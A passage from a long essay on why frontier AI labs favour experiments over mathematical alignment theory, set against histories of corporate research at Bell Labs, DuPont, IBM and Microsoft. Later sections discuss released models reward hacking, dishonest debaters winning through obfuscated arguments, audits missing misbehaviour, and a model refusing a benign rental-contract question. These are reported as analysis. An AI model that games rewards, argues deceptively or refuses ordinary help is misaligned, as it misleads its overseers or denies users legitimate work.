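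Kornhauser (1962), in *Scientists in industry*, described strains between scientists and their employers over goals, supervision, rewards and influence. A scientist may want to contribute to knowledge and win the respect of specialists elsewhere, while the firm wants something it can sell. Companies adapted by housing research in separate laboratories, letting staff publish, and creating a promotion ladder for scientists who did not want to become managers. So Kornhauser did not think the conflict made industrial science impossible. *The Management of Scientific Manpower* similarly recommended that managers talk with scientists often, but neither direct them closely nor give them complete autonomy.

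Later researchers found less conflict than this theory led them to expect. *Conditions of Strain and Accommodation in Industrial Research Organizations* (1965) reported only two of seven predicted sources of strain between scientists and managers at the one industrial laboratory it covered. Merrick (1975), in *Young Scientists and Their Work*, wrote that evidence for the clash of values had become "increasingly sparse" as research accumulated. These results don't refute Kornhauser, because the 1965 study attributed the low level of strain partly to the way the laboratory separated people's roles, which is the kind of accommodation he described.

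Steven Shapin, a historian of science, thinks sociologists largely assumed that the clash existed. *Who is the Industrial Scientist?* (Shapin 2004) compares their commentary with that of people who worked in industry, and *The Scientific Life* (2008) extends the argument. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Shapin believes that too many humanists and social scientists have lost touch with how modern science works. He proposes to rely instead on people who live the scientific life, according to another review in Physics Today.

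Few of the industrial scientists Shapin draws on complained about teamwork or commercial goals. One of his main sources, Kenneth Mees, ran Eastman Kodak's laboratories from 1912 to 1955 and held that "the best way to plan science is not to". But Smith (2009), in *It's like getting married*, objected that such descriptions have no more authority than the sociologists' own. Many of Shapin's sources were managers, who had reason to describe their staff as contented, and scientists who hated industry would mostly have left or never joined.

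Contentment is also weak evidence about slow research, because a mathematician who gives up a ten-year problem for a series of quick ones may be happy. Smith reports that Shapin himself thinks the fundamental fact about industrial research is that companies tolerate uncertainty less than universities do, because they must commit large sums before anyone knows the outcome. That difference alone could exclude slow mathematics, even if researchers and managers shared the same values.

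### What scientists give up for freedom

Job offers are more direct evidence of what freedom is worth to scientists than their opinions are. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern studied postdoctoral biologists to find out whether firms that let researchers pursue and publish their own work paid them less.

Comparing the salaries of different people would not answer this, because the best scientists tend to receive offers that are both better paid and freer. Stern therefore compared several offers to the same person. In simplified form, his equation is

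ln w(i, j) = a(i) + b · s(i, j) + e(i, j),

where w(i, j) is the salary that employer j offers scientist i, and s(i, j) measures how much scientific freedom comes with the job. The term a(i) absorbs whatever makes all of that scientist's offers high or low, and e(i, j) is everything else. If b is negative, freedom costs her money.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one biologist can earn $100,000 at a secretive firm or $80,000 at an open one, while a stronger biologist can earn $150,000 or $120,000. Each would have to give up 20% of her pay to work at the open firm. But if the first chooses the secretive firm and the second chooses the open one, comparing their salaries would wrongly suggest that openness raises pay by $20,000.

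Stern found that kind of trade-off, and it remained when he left out offers from universities. The 20–30% discount that Aghion and colleagues cite comes from this comparison. Scientists' taste for science may be worth even more than that, because openness can also raise salaries and so hide part of the discount. A firm whose scientists take part in outside research may learn of useful discoveries early and share some of the resulting profit with them.

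Individual scientists also differ widely from the average. In a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, *The Price of Silence* found some who would give up publishing for no extra pay. Those who wanted to publish mainly to advance knowledge asked for more compensation than those who wanted papers to help them find their next job. More able and better-trained scientists also asked for more, so restricting publication is most expensive when a firm hires the people it probably wants most.

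Both studies concern biologists and the right to publish, so they are only indirect evidence about mathematicians who want to spend five years on a proof. But they suggest that a company willing to allow unusual freedom could hire such mathematicians fairly cheaply. The cost of salaries is therefore unlikely to be what keeps them out of a wealthy lab.

### Claude Shannon at Bell Labs

AT&T provided most of America's telephone service for much of the twentieth century and ran Bell Laboratories with its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. Its local telephone companies paid it a small share of their revenue, and some of this money went to research, as Jon Gertner describes in *The Idea Factory* (2012). Telephone customers ultimately paid for Bell Laboratories' mathematical research through rates that regulators approved.

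Thornton Fry led the laboratory's mathematicians from the 1920s. They spent much of their time advising engineers who had got stuck, and in 1941 Fry argued that mathematicians were most useful to industry as consultants. This work gave managers a reason to keep mathematicians whose own research they could not follow.

Claude Shannon joined the group that year. He had been looking for a general theory of communication since at least 1939, when he described the idea in a letter to the engineer Vannevar Bush. During the war he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns and on secret codes. In 1948 he published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", which founded information theory. One of its results concerns a channel with bandwidth W, in hertz, where the signal has power S and random noise has power N. The highest rate at which anyone can send information reliably, in bits per second, is

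C = W · log₂(1 + S/N).

For a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, the limit is about 29,900 bits per second. A suitable code can make errors as rare as the user likes at any rate below the limit, but no code can do so above it. Shannon proved that such codes exist without giving a practical way to construct them, and engineers had no practical codes close to the limit until the 1990s.

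This is the kind of general result that alignment theorists hope for. It was also relevant to AT&T's main business from the start, and publishing it did the company little harm, because no rival telephone network could use it to take AT&T's customers.

Shannon later recalled that nobody at Bell Labs told him what to work on. He chose to leave for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1956, and the laboratory continued to employ mathematicians. The laboratory's income was secure until 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a government antitrust case.

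About nine years passed between Shannon's letter and his paper, but he did other useful work throughout. His wartime work included a classified 1945 report on the mathematics of secrecy. A manager who reviewed him every six months would have seen plenty of results. Bell Labs gave him freedom and time, but in his case it never had to decide whether to keep a theorist who had produced nothing for several years.

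### Charles Stine at DuPont

DuPont is the best-known case of a company that turned slow research towards products, though the research was in chemistry, not mathematics. In December 1926 Charles Stine, DuPont's chemical director, asked the executive committee to pay for fundamental research with no particular product in mind. DuPont could afford this because it had grown on explosives, lacquers and rayon and faced little competition, as Arora and Belenzon (2023) point out in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*.

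*Science and Corporate Strategy* (1988), David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith's history of DuPont's research, describes Stine's four reasons for funding the work. The research would bring the company prestige and help it recruit good chemists. DuPont could trade the results for information from other laboratories. Some of the research might also lead to products, but Stine thought it worth paying for even if none did.

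The committee agreed in 1927. Wallace Carothers arrived from Harvard the following year to study very long molecules, whose structure chemists still disputed. In April 1930 members of his group made neoprene, a synthetic rubber, and soon afterwards a polyester that they could draw into strong fibres.

That June the company promoted Stine. Elmer Bolton, who wanted research to have commercial aims, took over the department and pressed Carothers to look for a fibre that DuPont could sell. The group made nylon in 1935, and by 1940 women across America were buying nylon stockings.

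The research had been free of commercial aims for only about three years. That freedom ended partly because Stine, who had protected it, was promoted, and partly because the research succeeded, and neoprene and the new fibres gave Bolton something to develop. A lab theory group might also be moved towards development if one of its theorems suggested a training method. On Aghion and colleagues' model, that move need not be a mistake.

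DuPont did return to basic science. According to Arora and Belenzon, even MIT and Caltech together had fewer papers than DuPont in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* during the 1960s. The company later published fewer scientific articles, falling from 749 in 1994 to 245 in 2015, while its American patents roughly doubled. In 2016 it merged its central research organisation into its engineering division.

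### Benoit Mandelbrot at IBM

Benoit Mandelbrot joined IBM's research division in 1958 and stayed for 35 years. IBM dominated the computer industry for much of that time and could afford to employ a mathematician whose interests ranged from cotton prices to the shapes of coastlines. He did not combine these subjects into a single theory until 1975, in a book that introduced the word "fractal" for shapes that look similarly rough at many scales.

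Mandelbrot's most important supporter was Ralph Gomory, a mathematician who managed him and then directed IBM Research from 1970 to 1986. Gomory could judge the work himself, so nobody else in the company needed to understand it. In 1974 IBM made Mandelbrot a Fellow, a title that gives senior scientists wide freedom to choose their projects.

Early in his time at IBM, Mandelbrot helped with a practical problem. Computers were starting to exchange data over telephone lines, and the errors came in bursts. In 1963 he and a colleague, Jay Berger, showed that the errors also clustered at smaller scales. A bad hour contained long stretches with no errors, and each burst contained shorter gaps. This suggested that engineers should plan to detect errors and resend the data, since a stronger signal would not remove them all.

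IBM cut back its research in the early 1990s after record losses, and Mandelbrot left in 1993. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, reports that IBM's scientific publications rose from 594 in 1981 to 1,212 in 1992, then fell to 602 by 2006. Between 1992 and 2006, its annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

IBM had also changed how it rewarded scientists, who from 1989 had to earn 25% to 50% of their "points" through patents. Economists would expect this to make them neglect less measurable work, and the number of minor technical disclosures did fall sharply. But IBM's output of scientific papers kept rising for another three years. Publishing delays may explain part of that. Even so, the losses and a new demand that research units become more commercial fit the timing of the decline better than the points system does.

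### Microsoft and topological quantum computing

Microsoft's long investment in quantum computing is the closest parallel to a mathematical agenda in alignment, because the theory came many years before any machine that could test it. Michael Freedman, who had won a Fields Medal for his work in topology (the study of properties that stretching and bending don't change), joined the company in 1997.

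Quantum computers make errors because slight disturbances corrupt the information inside them. Freedman, the physicist Alexei Kitaev and others worked on a design that would store information in the way certain particle-like states wind around one another. A small wobble in a path does not change how the paths are braided, so it should not change the information. In the ideal theory, the remaining error shrinks roughly as

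e^(−L/ξ),

where L is the distance between the states and ξ is a length that depends on the material. Increasing L from 5ξ to 10ξ would cut the error about 150-fold.

In 2005 Microsoft opened a research group called Station Q at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Freedman ran it with the backing of Craig Mundie, a senior executive, and profits from Windows and Office paid for it. Mundie had retired by 2016, but the programme continued, and from that year the company put much more effort into building hardware.

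The physics has been much harder to establish than the mathematics. In 2018 a team in Delft that worked with Microsoft reported strong evidence for the states the design needs, but withdrew the paper in 2021 after other physicists found problems with the data. Microsoft announced a chip based on the design in February 2025. *Nature* published an accompanying paper, but the journal's editors noted that the results were not evidence that the device contained the necessary states, and many physicists were unconvinced.

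Microsoft paid for this research for more than 25 years without a commercial return. That is strong evidence that a public company can fund slow research, whether or not doing so was wise. But Microsoft hoped to profit eventually. If the design works, the company can patent parts of the machine and charge people to use it, whereas a proof about debate offers no comparable product. Freedman's team could also publish new theorems while the hardware lagged behind.

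### The decline of corporate science since 1980

These companies were unusual even among large firms, and many firms that once did science have since withdrawn from it. Arora and colleagues linked 4,608 American companies to 452,297 scientific articles that their employees published between 1980 and 2006. Comparing firms within the same industry, they found that publications fell by about 20% a decade.

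Part of this decline happened because new companies that did little science entered the sample. But among firms that were already publishing in the early 1980s, output fell by about 25% a decade. The number of articles in the most influential quarter of journals fell by about a third, while there was no clear change in the least influential quarter.

Firms might have published less because research had become more expensive or because it had become less valuable to them. Arora and colleagues tried to tell these apart using share prices and acquisition prices. If research had only become more expensive, firms' existing scientific output should have become more valuable. Instead, the value that investors and buyers placed on it fell, while the value of patents held up, which suggests that research had become less valuable to firms.

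The science remained useful. Patents relied on it at least as much as before, and the discoveries they relied on were no older. Companies apparently still wanted the results but had less reason to produce them themselves. They could increasingly buy inventions from universities and start-ups, and many had narrowed their businesses, so an unexpected discovery was less likely to suit them. Xerox invented the graphical user interface for computers, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it.

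Pressure from impatient investors is another possible cause, and the closest to the structural explanation. Arora and colleagues list it but call the evidence "hardly conclusive". They don't test their candidate causes against one another.

Arora and Belenzon later gave more weight to rivals' use of a company's research. In 1985, a company's own patents and those of its competitors cited its scientific papers about equally often. By 2015, competitors' patents cited them about twice as often as its own did. Government purchasing also changed. During the Cold War, a firm that won a research contest could often expect a large order for the resulting equipment. Contracts awarded without competition then fell from nearly 60% of the total in 1980 to about 30% by the mid-1990s, which made early research riskier for contractors.

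The threat from rivals applies to alignment too, because competitors can use a published theorem for free. Research has also generally moved to universities, and leaving mathematics to outsiders fits that pattern, which gives the division-of-labour explanation some historical support.

Arora and Belenzon found that in the 1920s and 1930s, the companies most inclined to do their own science were those that used advanced technology in fields where American universities lagged. General Electric, AT&T and DuPont built laboratories partly because nobody else was producing the science they needed. Alignment theory is also scarce outside AI labs, so a lab that thought it essential would have the same reason to do it.

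Specialisation also has a drawback. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) reports that patents have become less likely to draw on novel science, and that this decline is correlated with large firms' withdrawal from research. The correlation doesn't establish that the withdrawal caused the decline, but it fits the concern that outside theorists may have nobody at the labs to hand their work to.

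### Google's "hybrid approach"

Corporate research still flourishes in AI, but much of it developed under a different model from that of Bell Labs. Two years before Google bought DeepMind, Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012) explained in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* how the company organised computer science research. They wanted it to bring practical benefits to users "within a few years at most". Teams usually wrote code fit for a real product from the first day, and the same people often took an idea from research to a working service. In *Our Unique Approach to Research* (2012), a post announcing the paper, Google contrasted this favourably with testing ideas on "artificial prototypes".

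The arrangement was partly meant to avoid the trouble other companies had in passing results from a separate laboratory to their engineers. It also gave researchers enormous amounts of data and a quick answer when an idea failed. Spector and colleagues denied that this ruled out long projects. They tried to "factorize" such projects into shorter parts, each with measurable results and possible commercial value. A translation system suits this method because every improvement helps users, even if perfect translation is decades away.

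This method suits proofs less well, because an unfinished proof is rarely worth much. Spector and colleagues compared their approach to hill-climbing, in which each step must lead upwards from the last, and admitted that it might fail if progress required large leaps in very different directions. They also thought it probably favoured incremental research, and that people working so close to products could easily miss new developments.

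Three of Google's own researchers described how a way of organising work can favour some topics over others, which is unusually direct evidence for the structural explanation. But they defended their choice of method much as Rohin Shah later would, arguing that most progress in computer science comes from many small steps.

Google also made exceptions. It supported self-driving cars, which were far from its main business, and theoretical research. Its Market Algorithms group worked with the advertising teams to design and analyse the rules Google uses to choose and price advertisements. These researchers resembled Fry's mathematicians, but they worked on auctions instead of a telephone network. The 2012 paper does not describe how DeepMind works today, although the two-week rule that DeepMind's interpretability team later adopted also favours early, measurable results.

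### What protected slow work, and whether labs have it

Slow research lasted longest where a company had secure profits and someone powerful protected the work. It also helped if the researchers could advise other staff or attract good recruits. Frontier labs only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Earlier example | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Secure profits | AT&T's telephone monopoly | Google DeepMind has a very profitable parent. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors. All three have close rivals. |
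| A patron | Gomory at IBM | Possible but fragile. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its main advocate when Sutskever stopped working there. |
| Usefulness as consultants | Fry's group at Bell Labs | Largely untried. Theorists could help design tests or rules for debate, but few alignment theorems bear on current models. |
| Prestige in hiring | Stine's case for fundamental research at DuPont | Weak. Pay and access to models already attract applicants, though a Fields medallist on the safety team may help OpenAI recruit mathematicians. |

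The list comes from a biased sample. Suppose that 100 companies had each given a mathematician a powerful patron and ten years of freedom, and that 95 of them got nothing useful. Historians would mostly write about the other five. All five would have had a patron, so patronage would seem to work reliably, although it had failed 95% of the time. Nobody knows how many forgotten projects had the same advantages as Shannon's. Microsoft's programme partly corrects for this bias because people know about it even though it has not yet succeeded.

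This bias makes the cases poor evidence that slow research pays, but it matters much less to the claim that firms are structurally unable to do it. One clear counterexample is enough to refute that claim, and Bell Labs, IBM and Microsoft all employed people to work on mathematics that had no immediate product while remaining ordinary profit-seeking companies.

A company in a close race will probably still drop mathematical research that its managers can't judge, unless somebody with influence defends it. Even with such support, the earlier mathematicians rarely went long without producing a paper or solving an engineer's problem. The cases therefore show that firms can tolerate research with no obvious use, but not that they will wait years for a theorist who produces nothing.

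A frontier lab could quickly copy most of Fry's arrangement by hiring ten mathematicians, giving them a senior manager who understands their work, and letting them spend part of each week advising the people who design oversight experiments. Their salaries would be small compared with the cost of training a model. But the lab could not copy AT&T's freedom from close competitors, which allowed Shannon's managers to assume there would be time to use whatever he found.

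## The case that the ideas did not earn adoption

Bell Labs, IBM and Microsoft paid for slow mathematics when somebody influential believed in it. Perhaps few people at frontier labs believe in the mathematical agendas because they have found little in the ideas to persuade them. Supporters of this quality explanation argue mainly from the history of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which labs use to build all their current models.

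### Progress without theory

In 2023, before he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often relying on hunches and crude fixes, and that he expected alignment to go the same way. He respected Paul Christiano but doubted that heuristic arguments would align anything. He was equally doubtful about abstract work on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he thought was too remote from real systems.

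Aschenbrenner thought the labs' plan to improvise with each generation of models should be a fallback, and that far too few people were working on alignment. He wanted researchers to think hard about which methods could work on superhuman systems and then try them on existing ones.

Aschenbrenner argued that theory had rarely helped before, so it probably would not help now. He did not identify an error in Christiano's mathematics. Such a base rate is a sensible place to start when nobody can check an idea directly. But the advances he had in mind made models more capable, and a lab can usually measure capability soon after it trains a model. It is much harder to measure whether a system cleverer than its testers is aligned. Aschenbrenner also argued that slow progress on alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was unsolvable, because so little effort had gone into it. Theorists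 could make the same argument about their own slow progress.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from the same year, argues more carefully that science advances fastest when researchers work closely with what they study and keep checking their ideas against it. There are too many possible AI systems, failures and remedies to survey by reasoning alone, so a theorist could easily spend years on a problem that never arises and miss one that does. Some of the worst problems may appear only in models close to human ability, and some remedies, including debate, can't be tried without a capable model. Anthropic still sees a role for theory, and says that good experiments often improve it.

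The argument serves the interests of a company that builds frontier models, but that doesn't make it wrong. A theorist who has never observed a model's training will probably misjudge some of what matters.

A commenter on *PSA* gave a different reason for theory's weak position in 2026. Five years earlier, the commenter wrote, people assumed that building human-level AI would require some fundamental insight into intelligence, and they hoped the same insight would show how to steer the AI. Developers instead made progress with huge amounts of data and computing power, and improved their designs mostly by trial and error. On this view, good alignment research would ask narrow questions, such as whether reading a model's written reasoning is enough to catch it misbehaving.

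Christiano replied that many theorists had never made that assumption. He quoted his own essay from ten years earlier, where he wrote that a large neural network might reach human-level ability without any new idea about how intelligence works. Irving's recollections support Christiano. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when he arrived at OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already designing alignment schemes around language models. In early 2019, Irving wrote a document arguing that language was enough to reach human-level AI.

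So the objection does not apply to the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) or the theory of debate, both of which start from the kind of system that labs now build. It is stronger against agent foundations, whose proponents hoped to understand intelligence before anyone built it. Even there, it is weaker than it seems, because developers have built capable systems without understanding them but have not shown that they can make them safe that way.

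### Theorems that real networks do not satisfy

A more technical complaint is that the theorems rest on assumptions that don't hold for real networks, or give guarantees too weak to use. The simple learning theorem illustrates the second problem. It requires at least ln |H| / ε training examples, where ln |H| is the natural logarithm of the number of rules the learner could choose from and ε is the permitted error rate. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, the network can express at most 2 to the power of 52.8 million rules, so ln |H| is about 36.6 million. To guarantee an error rate below 15%, the theorem would require about 244 million images. Zhang and colleagues used 50,000, and the network fitted all of them and misclassified only about 14% of new images.

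They then replaced the labels on the training images with random ones. The network fitted those perfectly too, but did no better than chance on new images. The set of possible rules was the same in both experiments, so a theorem based only on the size of that set cannot explain why the network learned something useful in the first one. Theorists have since proved tighter bounds, but these usually guarantee much less than real networks achieve.

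Results in several of the mathematical agendas depend on idealized assumptions that don't hold for the models labs train. The main results of singular learning theory describe a learner that weighs every possible parameter setting as the amount of data grows without limit, while labs train one model by adjusting its parameters step by step. The result that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE assumes perfect debaters.

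Irving, who has a doctorate in computational physics, thinks theorists can often ignore such details. An engineer can calculate how a steel beam will bend without a theory of atoms, and physicists have found useful theories at many scales without understanding the scale below. He hopes for similarly general theories of alignment, perhaps ones that apply to any system that combines fast computation with a large collection of rules of thumb, whatever its internal design. The hope is reasonable, but engineers trust the theory of beams because they have tested it on many beams. A general theory of learning systems would need a comparable record on existing models before anyone should rely on it for superintelligence.

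### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

Few outsiders have formally reviewed this kind of mathematics. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had its technical advisers and several academics assess three of MIRI's recent papers on agent foundations, and it published the academics' reviews without their names. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and compared the papers to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It also tentatively judged the agenda less promising than other research it could support. Some of its advisers thought versions of the research could be valuable if MIRI pursued them well, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000.

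The next year it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One reason was that a machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding wrote a very positive review of MIRI's later work on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Most of the funder's advisers remained sceptical.

The 2016 review is evidence that the ideas were not good enough to earn adoption, because the reviewers had read the work and had no product to ship. But the review is a decade old and covers only three papers from one group. What happened afterwards also shows that a funder's view of such work can depend heavily on who reads it.

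Lab researchers have published few judgments of particular mathematical agendas, and those are fairly mild. Google DeepMind's safety strategy and its interpretability team both left some room for theory. A commenter on *PSA* who defended work on production models called ARC's research "an ambitious, speculative version of interp[retability]". None of them claims that the mathematics is wrong. They may have had no reason to write a refutation, but it is hard to find evidence that labs examined these agendas closely and rejected them.

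### What experiments on present models can miss

The usual reply to the case for experiments is that present models may be a poor guide to superintelligence. Nate Soares, who works at MIRI, argued in 2022 that an AI system's abilities might at some point spread quickly to many new domains while its alignment did not. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection gave people desires that led them to have children, and this worked well until people were clever enough to invent birth control. A scientist who scanned the brains of our primate ancestors might have decoded how those primates saw the world and still had no warning of this change.

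Soares also criticizes theoretical work. He thinks eliciting latent knowledge, one of ARC's best-known problems, sidesteps the difficulty because the proposed solutions assume that a system gains its abilities gradually through training. He considers John Wentworth's work on concepts one of the few proposals that address the right problem, but he doubts it will succeed. If Soares is right, labs rely too heavily on experiments, but that does not mean they should have adopted the available mathematical approaches.

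Some lab staff accept part of this argument. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by a researcher at Anthropic, points out that people can oversee a system less capable than they are by reading what it did and judging whether it behaved badly. They have no such source of correct answers for a more capable system. An experiment can still produce a score, but people may not be able to tell whether it is right.

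One of the two main answers from researchers who prefer experiments is Anthropic's 2025 proposal to audit a model several times during training, with many methods at once. If an audit finds a warning sign, researchers quickly look for the likely cause, rewind the training far enough to try again, and repeat the process until the system is complete. This does not require a theory of why the model is aligned, but at least one audit must catch the problem. Anthropic's checks gave no warning of the behaviour behind its security incidents in 2026.

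*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that people may never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They may only need to align a system slightly more capable than they are, which can then build a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust, and so on. Each step would resemble the one people had already managed. But mistakes could accumulate. If each step had a 95% chance of going well, ten in a row would go well only about 60% of the time. The process would also fail if capability jumped suddenly.

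Irving thinks experience with current models is not very reassuring, even about models at their level. Labs have tried hard to stop models from reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task as intended), but the models they release still do it. Another participant in the *PSA* discussion suggested that the easiest ways to align a weak model often depend on its being weak, so people who choose methods by how well they work now will tend to choose ones that later fail.

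### Obfuscated arguments

Theory might help here. For example, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes ran into with human debaters at OpenAI, can be stated precisely without a superintelligent system to test.

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. Quick tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater knows that factors exist but not what they are. The dishonest debater splits the candidate factors, up to the square root of the number, into two halves and claims that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater has to choose a half to dispute. The dishonest debater then splits that half again, and they continue until only one candidate remains, after about 1,000 rounds. The judge can check that candidate with a single division.

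A perfect debater would know the factor, choose the correct half every time and win. An honest debater that cannot find the factor has to guess, and its chance of guessing right in every round is about 1 in 2^1000. It will almost certainly lose, even though its answer is correct. In this example it could win by explaining the primality test to the judge, but many questions have no such shortcut.

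Changing the rules does not obviously help. The judge could accept the honest debater's word that the argument contains an error somewhere, but then a dishonest debater could make the same claim about a long, correct argument. Training makes the problem worse, because rewarding a system for winning debates encourages arguments whose errors are hard to locate.

Experiments on current models could easily miss the problem. Irving says that when models debate, their accuracy collapses after a couple of turns, while people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. Current models therefore fail before they reach the very long arguments that would defeat an honest opponent. A theorist can instead assume debaters that never lose track of the argument and ask whether new rules would let the honest one win.

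An empiricist can fairly reply that Barnes found the problem by experiment, without a frontier model. Irving recommends that labs combine theory with more small experiments, each designed to imitate a particular obstacle that superintelligence might bring. Besides, a lab that needs to train a model this year can do little with an exact statement of the problem if it has no solution to go with it.

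### Relativity, reactors and stealth aircraft

Another commenter on *PSA* claimed that since the eighteenth century, people had built every new science by trial and error, guided by a narrow understanding, and that abstract theory usually came much later. On this view, it would be strange to expect alignment to start with theory. Several people disagreed, which led to a long argument about precedents.

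One of them gave general relativity as an example of theory preceding experiment. Einstein began in 1907 with the idea that no local measurement can distinguish gravity from acceleration, and published his field equations in 1915. He predicted gravitational waves the following year, and physicists first detected them in 2015. The sceptic answered that general relativity is a famous exception, and that the earlier theory of special relativity grew out of puzzling experimental results.

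Even Einstein had more data to check general relativity against than this account suggests. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts more than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds a century. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated this extra shift from an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds, but the final version gave the right answer. Alignment theorists have no observations of superintelligence to check their theories against.

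The sceptic also claimed that physicists had no developed theory of reactors in 1942, when they built the Chicago Pile, the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction. A commenter who had read a history of the atomic bomb pointed out that physicists already understood chain reactions and control rods and knew what to measure. The sceptic withdrew the claim about the Chicago Pile and said it applied instead to the experimental piles of 1939 to 1941.

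The crucial quantity was k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Starting with N₀ neutrons, after g generations there are

N = N₀ · kᵍ.

After 100 generations, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 370 if k is 0.99 but grow to about 2,700 if k is 1.01. A small change in k can turn a pile that dies down into one that runs away. Physicists could not calculate k from first principles, because it depended partly on impurities in their materials. But they could study neutrons in piles too small to sustain a reaction, then use the theory to work out how large a working pile had to be.

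The sceptic asked whether people now understand alignment as well as physicists understood fission in 1940. They probably don't, because nobody has an equivalent of k that researchers can measure in a safe system and use to predict what a more dangerous one will do. The reactor is still the most encouraging precedent for theory in the exchange, since physicists predicted a sudden change in behaviour, but they needed experiments to do it.

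The commenter who brought up stealth aircraft also suggested comparing experiments and theory by asking whether a project could still succeed if one or the other became extremely expensive. The commenter thought engineers with good theory could still have built stealth aircraft and atomic bombs at perhaps 10 to 100 times the cost, but that no realistic budget would have been enough without theory. The commenter agreed, however, that biology and the first 50 years of aviation relied mostly on trial and error.

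The sceptic replied that the main obstacle to stealth had been finding materials that absorb radar. The other commenter said that materials cut an aircraft's radar signature by a factor of about ten, and its shape by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These figures came from memory of an engineer's account and were supported only by a rough comparison with an older spy plane. But theory certainly mattered. In the 1970s, Lockheed engineers calculated a suitable shape with the help of work on diffraction published in 1962 by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev. They could also test a model by putting it on a pole and pointing a radar at it.

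Rockets are a poor example of theory coming first. Chinese inventors built them by experiment centuries before anyone worked out how to reach orbit, and one sceptic noted that the British fired about 300 at Copenhagen in 1807. But cases like this don't show what happens when theorists can't test their work at all. One defender of theory in the *PSA* discussion conceded that such theory "does not have a good historical track record", but still preferred it, arguing that the only full test of a method for aligning superintelligence is to build a superintelligence, and a failed test could kill everyone. Others replied that tests on weaker systems might also be useful, and that people can delay superintelligence only for so long.

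Perhaps the most useful example in the exchange is canned food. People learned to preserve food in sealed containers before they knew about germs, but someone without germ theory might not think of boiling the can on the first attempt. Understanding matters most for problems that allow only a few attempts. The two sides mainly disagree about whether alignment is such a problem, and examples from physics can't settle that.

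### A defence of both kinds of work

The longest reply to *PSA*, which another participant attributes to Christiano, rejects the choice between theory and experiments. The writer estimates that a few hundred people work directly on alignment, many more than Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett's list suggests. The writer also thinks it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental research, such as techniques for supervising models or studies of how they generalise, does not help with superintelligence.

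The same reply calls ARC's work some of the most promising on the conceptual difficulties of alignment. It says there is a real chance that other methods will break down if AI progress suddenly accelerates, or will never work particularly well. It adds that machine-learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community (which funds much of the field) "are predictably underrating more scalable and foundational work".

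If Christiano wrote this, his praise for ARC is not impartial, because he founded it. That also makes his defence of incremental work more persuasive, because it concedes a good deal to groups that compete with ARC for staff and money. The reply counts against the claim that nobody who understands current models takes theory seriously, but it doesn't explain why people underrate foundational work. In a separate comment, Christiano offers a partial reason unrelated to careers or deadlines. As AI improves, the problems of current models become more like the long-term problems people worry about, so incremental work looks more attractive.

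### The learned-experience explanation

Irving thinks lab researchers distrust theory because experiments have served them well. Experiments made models more capable and then, to some degree, made them behave better in everyday use, and he told 80,000 Hours that researchers get "all of the dopamine hits" from this. He thinks this pattern very possibly won't continue once models exceed human ability, but he wants people to pursue both theory and experiments.

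In 2018 or 2019, Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, sketched their disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then made it larger, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving doubted that it would survive the shift he expects when models exceed human ability. Sparrow's racist poems made him more distrustful.

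Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, suggested that much more capable models would surely generalise better than Sparrow did. Irving agreed that they might, but said he had recently asked one of Anthropic's newest models about his rental contract and it had refused to help, treating the question as something like a suspected cyberattack. One refusal is very little evidence about superintelligence, but lab researchers also extrapolate from the systems they happen to have seen, none of which are superintelligent.

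Unlike the structural explanation, this one does not depend on deadlines, chips or managers who want quick results. A researcher who had watched experiments succeed for ten years could keep running them even with tenure at a university, which would help explain why agent foundations is scarce outside the labs too. If a lab relaxed its reviews and product deadlines, the same staff would probably propose mostly the same experiments.

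Someone can distrust theory in general without ever reading a proof from ARC, so this distrust is not a judgement on the quality of the mathematics. Aschenbrenner's base rate roughly expresses this kind of experience, and it would count equally against a good theorem and a bad one. If experiments continue to work once AI systems exceed human ability, the distrust will have been justified, and labs will have lost little by ignoring the theorists. If they don't, labs may have passed over good ideas because of a habit that had worked well until then.

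The explanations can overlap. Irving also says that labs neglect theory for "various cultural and historical reasons", which could include whom they hire and whose work they admire. He also suspects a kind of evaporative cooling, in which the people left at labs are increasingly those who trust good behaviour to generalise. Once leaders who trust experiments have hired mostly experimenters, that preference becomes part of how the organisation works, and a lone theorist might struggle there even without deadlines.

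The careers of people who leave labs might help to separate the effects of researchers' habits from those of how labs are organised, but the few examples conflict. Irving left and cofounded an organisation with a large theory programme, which may support the structural explanation, although he already distrusted generalisation when he worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike left OpenAI over its priorities and went to another lab that favours experiments.

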